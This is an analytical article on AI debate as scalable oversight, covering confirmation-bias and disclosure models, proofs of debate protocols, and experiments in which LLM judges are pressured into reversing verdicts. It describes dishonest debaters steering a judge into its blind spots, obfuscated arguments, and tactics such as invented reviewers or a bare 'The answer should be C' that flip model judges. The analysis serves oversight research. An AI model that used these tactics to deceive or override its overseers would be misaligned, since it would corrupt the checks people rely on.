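A debate judge may never learn the right answer, so the opposing debater has to supply independent evidence. This works if the opponent can show the judge a flaw in the argument. If it can only assert that there is one, the judge may doubt the opponent instead. Debaters are rewarded for winning a single debate, not for a lasting reputation, but the judge's trust still matters within that debate. If a debater opens with a true but surprising claim, the judge may reasonably trust everything it says afterwards less. Even a debater with the correct answer therefore has a reason to leave out surprising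 truths.

Advisers may slant their recommendations even when they want nearly the same thing as the person they advise. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal, who can reject them all. The agent shares the principal's preferences among the projects but ignores the value the principal gets from rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the agent leans towards projects that look better to the principal, even when another project would be better for both. Some pandering remains even under the best decision rule the principal could commit to without using payments. A debate judge that may reject both answers could give debaters a similar reason to prefer a plausible answer to a surprising one.

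### Growing more confident in a false belief

Unlike the readers and supervisors above, who weigh evidence correctly, the people in Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias unknowingly misread it.

Rabin and Schrag base this assumption on psychological experiments. In one by Darley and Gross, students estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level after seeing her in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Their average estimates were 4.29 and 3.90 school grades. Other students in each group also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success. They interpreted this ambiguous evidence in opposite ways, and their average estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

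In the model, a person begins with no preference between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ, which is more than one half. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the person currently believes, they have probability q of misreading it as support. Otherwise they follow Bayes' rule.

Suppose θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5. While the person believes the false hypothesis, 25% of signals support it and the person misreads half of the other 75% as supporting it, so 62.5% of signals strengthen the false belief. By a standard result on random walks, a false belief one signal away from even odds has a 0.375/0.625, or 60%, chance of ever returning to even odds, which leaves a 40% chance that the person never gives it up. While the person believes the true hypothesis, 87.5% of signals seem to support it, and the chance of returning to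 even odds is only one in seven.

A person who starts from even odds gets a misleading first signal a quarter of the time, so they get stuck on the false hypothesis with probability 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. They settle on the true one with probability 0.75 × 6/7, or about 64%. Otherwise they return to even odds and the process starts again, so about 13% of people eventually become certain of the false hypothesis.

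A person can get stuck like this only if q exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third when θ is 0.75. More evidence can then make a mistake worse, whereas at lower values of q it eventually corrects every mistake. The last column below is for someone who starts out leaning the wrong way, as if they had already received one misleading signal.

| Accuracy of each signal, θ | Chance of misreading, q | Ends certain of the false hypothesis, starting neutral | Ends certain of it, starting with a wrong lean |
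|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 13% | 48% |
| 75% | 75% | 22% | 82% |
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 72% |
| 60% | 75% | 38% | 89% |

Rabin and Schrag also show that, on average, people with this bias are too confident in whichever hypothesis they favour. An observer who knew about the bias should sometimes conclude that the opposite hypothesis is more likely. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this happens about 27% of the time after fifty signals. Someone who has only just changed their mind is probably not confident enough, because they had been misreading evidence for their new view.

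The entrenched judge in the worked model discounts opposing arguments, which is milder than counting them as support. Rabin and Schrag say that their results would be qualitatively the same if people merely overlooked contrary evidence. If a person overlooks a contrary signal with probability q, the false belief grows stronger only when (1 − q)θ is less than 1 − θ, that is, when q exceeds 2 − 1/θ. This threshold is twice the earlier one, so at θ = 0.75 the person would have to overlook more than two thirds of the contrary evidence.

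In this model the signals arrive at random, while debaters choose what to show the judge, which can help an honest debater. Rabin and Schrag note that the bias is weaker when evidence is less ambiguous, so Alice should look for evidence that is hard to misread. But Bob also speaks in every round. A judge that notices which side each argument supports, but not how strong it is, receives about as many signals for the false answer as for the true one. That puts θ close to one half, which is the worst case in the model. As θ approaches one half, even a slight bias makes it almost certain that a person will keep a wrong initial belief.

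### When opposed parties bring out the truth

The most encouraging result for debate comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the parties can withhold facts but can't make them up. They found that competition isn't enough in general if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for a sophisticated decision-maker.

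Suppose a contractor has run ten tests on a bridge, and the bridge passed six and failed four. The mayor wants to know the pass rate. The contractor wants him to think it is high, and a rival wants him to think it is low. Both have all ten results and can show him any of them, but neither can forge one.

A sophisticated mayor doesn't need the rival. He can treat every missing result as a failure, but only if he knows that there were ten tests and which way the contractor wants to mislead him. The contractor then gains by showing all six passes, and the mayor arrives at 60%.

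A naive mayor assumes that the evidence he sees is all there is. If he hears only from the contractor, he sees six passes and concludes that the bridge always passes. If the rival then shows him the four failures, he estimates a 60% pass rate without needing to be suspicious of anyone. Neither side can do better by withholding any of these results. If the contractor showed only five passes, the mayor's estimate would fall to 56%, and if the rival showed only three failures, it would rise to 67%.

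Suppose the mayor is about to make a decision he wouldn't make with all the facts. Because the parties' interests are opposed, one of them would prefer the fully informed decision, and that party can show him everything. So a wrong decision can't last as long as someone can still reply.

This argument depends on several assumptions. At least one party who would gain from correcting the mistake must have the missing facts, be able to prove them and have enough time to do so. Kovařík and Carey's example of the twenty switches fails the time condition, because the debate can end before Alice has revealed them all. The mayor may be naive about people's motives, but he must reach the right conclusion once he has seen all the evidence.

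That last condition excludes both of the faulty judges. Suppose the mayor already believes that the bridge is safe and counts each failure as half a failure. After seeing all ten results, he puts the pass rate at 6/8, or 75%. If he orders repairs only when the rate is below 70%, he wrongly leaves the bridge alone, and the rival has no more evidence to show him. A capitulating mayor might start from the correct 60% and then add five points for each complaint the contractor makes beyond the rival's total. Full disclosure doesn't protect him either, because the parties move his estimate by complaining rather than by presenting evidence.

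Debate meets the requirement of opposed interests better than most markets do, because two debaters in a zero-sum game can't both profit from a judge's trust. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, study firms whose customers aren't suspicious enough when a firm keeps quiet about its quality. They find that neither competition between firms nor the presence of more sophisticated buyers necessarily protects these customers. Two firms competing for buyers may still both profit from those who trust too easily.

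### When nobody can verify the claims

Suppose the mayor can't see the test results and has to rely on what each side tells him. The contractor will claim ten passes whatever the results were, and the rival will claim ten failures. The proof in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* implies that a sound mayor ignores both claims and decides based on his initial beliefs. A naive mayor does worse, because he believes whichever claim he finds more persuasive.

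Courts also depend on interested parties for information. *The Information of Interested Parties* (Sanchirico, 2001) starts from the fact that civil, criminal and administrative enforcement all need to match punishments and rewards to what people did. A party to a case has a stake in what the court finds, so its word alone is weak evidence.

Many debates fall between these extremes. The judge can fully verify the pixel that Alice reveals, or a quotation it can look up. It can only indirectly check her interpretation that the rectangle shows a cat's eye. Punishing false statements that the opponent exposes, as Irving and colleagues propose, can discourage lying even when the judge can't check every claim itself. But the opponent still has to convince the judge that the statement was false. If the judge believed the statement before the debate, or gives in when the liar repeats it, the judge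 may punish the wrong debater.

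## What the proofs of honest debate assume about the judge

In the mathematical proofs about debate, the debaters must narrow their disagreement until all that remains is one step the judge can check alone, so the judge doesn't have to weigh two long cases against each other. The honest debater wins if the judge gets that step right. The proofs therefore depend on what kind of mistakes the judge makes there and on whether a debater can choose the step.

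### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the argument by counting prime numbers. The judge can check whether any one number is prime but has no time to check them all. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob disagrees, so Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice must split that half too.

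| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now checks 91, finds that it is 7 × 13, and rules for Bob. Alice could choose where to put her extra prime, but at each split it had to be in one of the parts. The judge did six additions and one check. For a count up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

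The general theorem covers any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an extremely long time. For every such problem, there is a fast judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. In the proof, Alice has a winning strategy if she can make an opening statement and then respond to whatever Bob says, until the judge accepts her case. Without an opponent, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof.

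Persistence doesn't help a debater in this game. A reliable judge reaches the same result on whether 91 is prime no matter who asserts it or how often. The rules also stop a debater from replacing a failed challenge with a new one. In another of the paper's examples, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and names the lemma where she thinks the first mistake occurs. If that lemma holds up, she loses and can't attack the next one.

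The judge's initial verdict doesn't matter either. A judge could be certain that there are 26 primes up to 100 and still rule for Bob, because under the rules its decision doesn't depend on its view of the whole question.

### A judge that gets the last step wrong

Now suppose the judge is entrenched in the belief that 91 is prime and dismisses Bob's "7 × 13", but is right about the other 99 numbers. Alice can claim 26 primes and, at each split, put the false count in the half that contains 91. Bob has to challenge that half because all her other counts are true. When the debate reaches 91, the judge rules for Alice.

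An honest Alice does no better. If she claims 25, Bob can challenge whichever range contains 91 until she has to say that 91 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. Perfect play leads to the answer the judge would reach by checking every number itself, mistakes included, so the wrong answer, 26, wins every time even though the judge is wrong about only 1% of the numbers.

The digit experiment shows this kind of steering. When the image classifier saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread across the digits. Irving and colleagues found that when a dishonest debater chose half of the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

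Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect something similar when AI systems do safety research on questions where human judgement is systematically flawed. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that optimising the systems' work against human review leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

A judge that gives in fails differently at the final check. Suppose the judge works out that 91 is not prime, but in 40% of debates gives in to whoever speaks last. If a coin toss decides the speaking order, the honest debater wins 80% of the time. Alice gains nothing by steering the debate to 91, because the judge is just as likely to give in over any other number.

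Repeating the debate helps with this fault. The majority verdict of five separate debates would be right about 94% of the time. But if the liar always speaks last, the honest debater wins only 60% of single debates, and if the judge also gave in more than half the time, the majority verdict would be less accurate than a single verdict. Repeating the debate doesn't help with the judge that believes 91 is prime.

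### Claims that nobody has answered

The argument about primes also assumes that the debate lasts long enough to reach a single number. If it ends just after Alice claims there are 11 primes between 51 and 100, Bob has no chance to reply, and the judge needs a rule for claims that nobody has refuted.

In competitive debating between people, a claim usually stands if the other side doesn't answer it. This rule favors the last speaker, because nobody can answer them. The speaker before that can make a false claim that takes two turns to refute, and earlier speakers can likewise make false claims that take more turns to refute than remain. The rule creates a last-word bonus even when the judge never gives in to pressure.

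If the judge instead rules for whichever answer seems more likely, an exposed lie may count for little, especially early in training, when both debaters often lie. Such a judge could also let Alice win without supporting her claim if it trusts the first speaker. Ruling against the first debater caught in a falsehood has a similar flaw, because Alice can state her total and refuse to split it to avoid giving more numbers that could be caught as false.

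One solution is for the judge to give a claim only as much credit as the remaining rounds could justify. If three rounds remain and Bob doesn't challenge a claim, the judge assumes Alice could have defended it for three rounds. If none remain, the judge accepts only what is obvious to it. When the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, the rest of the debate is about that claim alone, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate. Alice then has a reason to justify her answer, because an unsupported answer loses to a supported one.

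This removes most of the reward for having the last word, but when no rounds are left, the judge falls back on its own beliefs. In a short debate, an entrenched judge would therefore return to its initial verdict. It is also unclear how much a judge should infer when an answer can survive a debate of a given length.

Another option is to end the debate at random. If the debate has a 20% chance of ending after each statement, a false claim always has an 80% chance of facing a reply. Neither debater can save a lie for the final turn because neither knows which turn will be the last.

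In the original proposal, the debate stops when one debater gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind, however confident the judge already is. In the holiday example, Bali looks obviously better than Alaska until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This rule works badly with either faulty judge, because a capitulating judge gives debaters no reason to stop, and an honest debater facing an entrenched judge may give up at once.

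### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater can compute anything. But a liar might make an argument that is easy to produce and takes too long to refute in practice. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design debates in which the honest side needs to do only slightly more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They call the method doubly efficient because the judge also does little work.

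The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people, and the judge can consult it directly. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Either debater can also question separate copies of its opponent that cannot communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

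The first theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Under this assumption, the honest debater always wins for any computation of manageable length that relies on human judgements, and the judge needs only a fixed number of those judgements however long the computation is. But Alice has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single AI system, with no opponent, can efficiently prove the result of this kind of computation.

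People don't always give the same answer, so another theorem lets the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to collect the existing studies, discard any with clear flaws and combine the rest. Alice carries out the plan, and for one study she predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

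The honest side is then guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The theorem requires that small changes in the oracle's answers have a limited effect on the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras measure this effect with a number K. If every answer's probability changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result must change by less than K points.

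For example, suppose a plan depends on the answers to a thousand questions and succeeds only if every answer is yes. If the probability of each yes falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of success falls to 37%, so K must be in the hundreds. A plan that follows the answer to just one of those questions, chosen at random, needs a K of only about 1. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. Even with K = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, which is far from practical.

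Both theorems define correctness by the oracle's answers. Suppose the raters wrongly believe that every small study is flawed, and 90% of them reject a small but sound study. An honest debater in this protocol must predict a 90% rejection rate. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees that the debate reproduces the raters' mistake.

Capitulation causes a different problem because the proofs assume that the oracle's answer depends only on the question. If 75% of raters find a flaw when Alice speaks last but only 55% do when Bob speaks last, there is no single percentage for Alice to predict. The protocol avoids this if the raters see the disputed study but not the debaters' arguments. Raters who need arguments to judge the study are harder to protect from this effect.

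The limit on K gives some protection against a judge that is slightly wrong about everything. If pressure changes each answer's probability by at most 2 points and K is 3, the final result changes by less than 6 points. But the limit guarantees almost nothing when a judge is completely wrong about a few questions, which is how an entrenched judge behaves. The paper leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on a limited but arbitrary subset of questions, or on a random one.

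### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out the whole argument gives up much of what made the recursive game attractive, but keeping the recursion leads to a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but finding a factor would take impossibly long, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false but can't tell which.

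*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express this uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and must break that claim down in turn. In every round, she receives a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and a penalty if they differ the other way. Only the last round uses human judgement.

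In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she can't expect to gain by challenging his estimates. Suppose she picks a claim at random, says that 90% is too low, and the truth is then revealed. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

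The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, can answer every smaller question and has a stable argument, she can earn at least a certain average reward against any opponent. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to a limit that depends on how often her answers are right, and he doesn't need much more computing power than she does. Another theorem assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. Under the same conditions, if training reaches an equilibrium, Alice answers almost every question correctly.

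An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this argument a stability number, ρ, of 4, because a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. The current version of their paper, from July 2026, fixes an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

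Stability doesn't protect against one mistaken belief that affects many parts of an argument. A judge that distrusted all small studies might wrongly reject a quarter of the favourable ones at once, which would be enough to change the majority. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate and similar methods will work on such problems, because these methods lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

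The last round also carries the largest reward. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost to his earlier lies. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, the reward for the opening answer is at most 1/256, or about 0.004, while the reward for the final check can reach 1. If Alice could raise the judge's chance of agreeing with her by half a percentage point through pressure that Bob's estimate didn't allow for, she would gain 0.005 on average, which is more than she could get for a correct opening answer.

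She cannot do this under the protocol as written, because neither debater speaks to the judge at the final check, and any facts the judge needs from Alice come from a fresh copy of her that has not seen the debate. A version in which the judge read the whole transcript would lose this protection.

None of this helps with an entrenched judge. If the judge will wrongly say yes, Bob avoids a loss by predicting yes too, and both debaters then work from the judge's mistake. The paper names systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

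### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025, UK AI Security Institute) proposes a partial solution. It again treats the human as an oracle, but assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. If we know which questions the human gets wrong, other methods would have to handle those errors.

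His protocol gives Bob limited power to overrule the judge. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Before they argue, Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge answers one of those questions, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors that small.

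The judge who believes that 91 is prime counts 26 primes instead of 25, so Alice can't win by claiming the true number. She can't win by claiming 26 either, because an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule the judge on one number out of a hundred, and he would choose 91. But despite the judge's mistake, she can still show that there are between 25 and 27, which is vaguer but true, since changing one answer can't move the judge's count outside that range.

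The protocol has to specify which set of questions the fraction is measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 1%. Irving says a low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough for safety. Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters bring to the judge, but they may not know the mix of ordinary questions. The error rate on either set is still an assumption.

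Bob's rule may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it whether to reject each answer. Cliff returns to the same saved state after every question, so it can't change its rule to suit the argument. The protocol tests Cliff on a sample of questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a good rule in advance, which could be very hard.

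In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε when many questions have no known right answer to compare with the human's. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers, which would help to estimate the error rate if developers also knew the mix of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the work they needed, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second method, which sets ε by usefulness rather than safety, "isn't amazing".

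Dai also worried that Bob could overrule every answer that mattered to a narrow question, because those answers would be a tiny fraction of all possible ones. The example with primes has the same problem if the debate is only about whether 91 is prime, because Bob then needs to overrule just one answer and Alice can never prove her case.

Roger Dearnaley objected in another comment that human errors have more structure than a single rate can describe. A tired or rushed judge may err fairly randomly, but a manipulated judge errs in a direction someone else chose. This matters especially for capitulation, because a fixed ε assumes that the errors exist before the debate. A capitulating judge may correctly judge that 91 is not prime until a debater talks it out of that answer, and the debater could do the same with any other number.

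## Experiments that challenge a model judge's verdict

To test how easily a language model can be talked out of a verdict, researchers can let it give one and then object. In most of these experiments nobody defends the verdict, so the judge sees only one side of a debate. The results still show which objections work, and therefore which habits a debater would learn if it trained against such a judge.

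### Ten rounds of objections

*Jagged Judges*, published in August 2026, is the broadest test. It gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI 14 judging tasks of the kind companies already hand to models, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply is safe, whether a comment is toxic, or whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The judges gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then objected to each judge's first verdict for up to ten turns, and counted a change in score only if it was at least two points.

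The mildest of four objections was to ask the judge whether it was sure and tell it to reconsider. The second was a counterargument. The third attributed the counterargument to an invented expert with 15 years of experience, and the fourth was a claim that three independent reviewers, also invented, all disagreed with the judge, with an argument from each. One test cycled through the four objections in random order. In another, a second model wrote each new objection after reading the judge's latest reply.

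| Objection | Yes-or-no verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Invented expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
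| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The study reports higher headline figures, with judges changing 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted objections and 62–91% under the adaptive persuader. The first range matches the yes-or-no task results for the script with three invented reviewers, which was the most effective script on most of those tasks. On one task with a five-point scale, the plain counterargument changed only 2.2% of verdicts. For the second range, a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, whereas a debate judge faces one opponent at a time.

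Most of the ten-turn figures in the table are well above what chance variation would produce. When the researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, the judges changed only 2–9% of their verdicts on average. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports the same contrast on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which a model compares chatbots' answers. Its judges were very stable when asked neutrally to evaluate the answers again, but "substantially reversible" when challenged on their decision.

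In *Jagged Judges*, which challenged judges over ten turns, repeating one of the three milder objections had almost no further effect after the second turn, because the verdicts that were going to change had already changed. The worked model assumed instead that every challenge moves a capitulating judge by the same amount. The adaptive persuader continued to change verdicts in every round. A debater trained against these judges would therefore learn to read the judge's stated reasons and attack them, and would repeat a mild objection only briefly.

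Claiming from the start that three reviewers disagreed with the verdict, then repeating the claim word for word, changed more verdicts than alternating it with weaker objections. In a real debate, the opponent could point out that the reviewers don't exist, but the judge might be unable to check who was right.

### How much of this is capitulation

Most of these objections contain arguments, and a judge may be right to change its verdict after reading a good one. Only "Are you sure?" contains no argument, so it gives the clearest evidence of a judge giving in. Repeating it for ten turns changed 27% of yes-or-no verdicts.

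The invented expert's objection adds little to the counterargument except a claim of authority, so it helps show how much authority alone sways the judge. On yes-or-no tasks, it raised the share of changed verdicts by only about 2 percentage points. The three reviewers had a much larger effect, but they brought two extra arguments as well as a claim of agreement, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A judge that believed the reviewers were real would also have had a good reason to take them seriously. Its fault would then be accepting a factual claim too readily, which a debater could exploit just as easily.

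Judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts when challenged. On the first turn, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on average across the four scripted objections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges when nobody objected, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A developer would therefore learn little about a judge's resistance to pressure by asking it the same question twice. Resistance alone also doesn't make a judge good, because a judge that never changes its verdicts can't correct the wrong ones.

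The pairing of persuader and judge also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of verdicts when the judge was another copy of itself, 62% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% when it was another company's model. Grok 4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern and changed only 19% of its own verdicts. If a developer builds the debaters and judge from the same model, the debaters may start out unusually good or unusually poor at persuading the judge.

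Pressure also changed more verdicts on harder questions. The more the nine judges disagreed in their first verdicts on an item, the more likely they were to change those verdicts. On one safety dataset, judges challenged by the invented reviewers changed 27% of their yes-or-no verdicts where human annotators had agreed unanimously and 37% where the annotators had split. This matters for debate because debate is meant for questions on which a judge is unsure.

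The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, which raises the overall rates. When they repeated one yes-or-no safety task with a random sample, scripted objections changed 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% for the borderline items. At least one of the three adaptive persuaders succeeded on 70% of items in both samples, so their success on that task was apparently not limited to borderline items.

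### Do objections make a judge less accurate?

Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* have reference answers. Between 56% and 63% of verdict changes under scripted objections moved away from the reference answer, and this rose to 70% under the adaptive persuader. The paper concludes that the judges' tendency to please outweighs accurate reassessment. These percentages can't support that conclusion unless we also know how accurate the judges were before anyone objected.

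Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts right, then under pressure changes a quarter of the right verdicts and a quarter of the wrong ones. It makes 20 right verdicts wrong and 5 wrong verdicts right, so 80% of its changes are harmful. The harmful share equals the judge's initial accuracy whenever the judge is equally likely to change right and wrong verdicts.

More generally, for yes-or-no verdicts,

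harmful changes / helpful changes = (right at first / wrong at first) × (chance that a right verdict changes / chance that a wrong one does)

The last ratio shows whether a verdict's correctness affects how likely the judge is to change it. The table below gives the inverse, which is how many times as likely a wrong verdict is to change as a right one. A value of 1 means that the judge is equally likely to change right and wrong verdicts, and a higher value means that it is more likely to change wrong ones.

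| Initial accuracy | If 60% of changes are harmful | If 70% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 1.71 |

So a 60% share of harmful changes would be alarming in a judge that started at 50% accuracy and fairly reassuring in one that started at 80%. *Jagged Judges* doesn't report the judges' initial accuracy, and its other results narrow the possible range only slightly. If the adaptive persuader changed 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 30% of those changes were corrections, at least 16% of verdicts were wrong at first, so initial accuracy was at most about 84%. This limit is rough because the two percentages are averages over different sets of tasks, and it doesn't rule out any row of the table.

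Scripted and adaptive objections attacked the same first verdicts, so differences in initial accuracy don't affect the comparison between them. The ratio of harmful to helpful changes was between 1.3 and 1.7 under the scripts and 2.3 under the adaptive persuader, which must therefore have been relatively better than the scripts at overturning correct verdicts. A skilled persuader who argues against whatever the judge believes seems to make the final verdict depend less on the truth.

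The practical harm doesn't depend on this analysis. If 54.5% of verdicts change and 70% of the changes are for the worse, accuracy falls by about 22 percentage points. A company that let users appeal a model's decisions would have reason to worry about that drop. But an appeal always challenges the verdict, whereas in a debate one side challenges it and the other defends it. The effect on debate therefore depends on whether correct challenges succeed more often than mistaken ones.

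In the study, changes to yes-or-no verdicts leaned towards the stricter answer, such as "unsafe", while changes on the five-point scale leaned towards the more lenient one. The direction depends partly on how many verdicts started on each side, because only a verdict of "safe" can change to "unsafe". If the pattern also reflects a real tendency in the judge, the choice of scale would favour one debater before the argument begins.

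### The same rebuttal in two formats

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides the missing comparison for an earlier group of models, separating the answers that models got right at first from those they got wrong. Kim and Khashabi asked eight models multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects, then found cases in which two models disagreed. They used one model's reasoning as a rebuttal of the other's answer. These rebuttals were sincere attempts to answer the question, as far as a model can be sincere, and some of them were wrong.

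For most models, the researchers selected cases so that the first answer was right half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the rebuttal came from a model that had answered correctly. They then varied how they presented the opposing answer. In the follow-up format, a user challenged the model after it had answered. In the side-by-side format, the model read both answers in one message and picked the one it judged more accurate.

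The table shows how often, on average, the eight models adopted the opposing answer. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the initial accuracy above which that kind of challenge does more harm than good.

| How the model met the opposing answer | First answer right | First answer wrong | Harmful above an accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
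| Follow-up, full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Follow-up, half the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| Follow-up, formally worded, answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| Follow-up, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Follow-up, casual remark on where the reasoning diverges | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| Follow-up, "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

Although the models gave in too easily, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every format. Half the first answers were right, so about half the changes would have been harmful if the models had changed answers at random, but only 34–45% were. The design partly explains this result, since every challenge to a wrong answer drew on a model that had answered correctly, and all but the casual remark stated the right answer outright.

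The same rates give a very different result for a judge that starts out 80% accurate. If someone challenged every verdict with full reasoning, then out of every 100 verdicts the judge would change 36 from correct to wrong and 13 from wrong to correct. Its accuracy would fall to 57%, and 73% of its changes would be harmful. That is higher than the 70% in *Jagged Judges*, even though the judge would still be more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one. The calculation assumes that the rates would carry over to easier questions, where they might well be lower.

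Kim and Khashabi subtract the first column from the second and call the result a correction rate, which they describe as the net gain in accuracy. For the side-by-side format, this rate is 24.6 percentage points. But each column covers only about half the answers, so the actual gain in accuracy is about 12 points. The ranking of the formats stays the same, with side by side giving the largest gain.

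### What a debater would learn from the wording

Two of the follow-ups contain the same evidence, a single answer letter. The formally worded one, which presented the answer as reasoning to assess and included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis, succeeded 24% of the time. The other, "The answer should be C", succeeded 84.5% of the time, more often than a complete argument did. Some models may have obeyed it as an instruction, or may not have reviewed their earlier reasoning because nothing prompted them to, but a debater could use the sentence to the same effect in either case.

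Replacing the reasoning with a flat assertion helps challengers whether they are right or wrong, but it helps the wrong ones slightly more. A challenger with the right answer would raise its success rate from 66% to 93%, a gain of 27 points, while one with a wrong answer would go from 45% to 76%, a gain of about 31. The worked model predicted this kind of difference because a debater with weaker arguments loses less by leaving them out.

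The quality of the argument still had some influence. Another model gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. Rebuttals that had changed the first model's verdict scored 0.9 points higher on average than the original arguments, while those that had failed scored 2.6 points lower. So a debater that gives reasons benefits from giving good ones, though with many of these models it would do even better by giving none.

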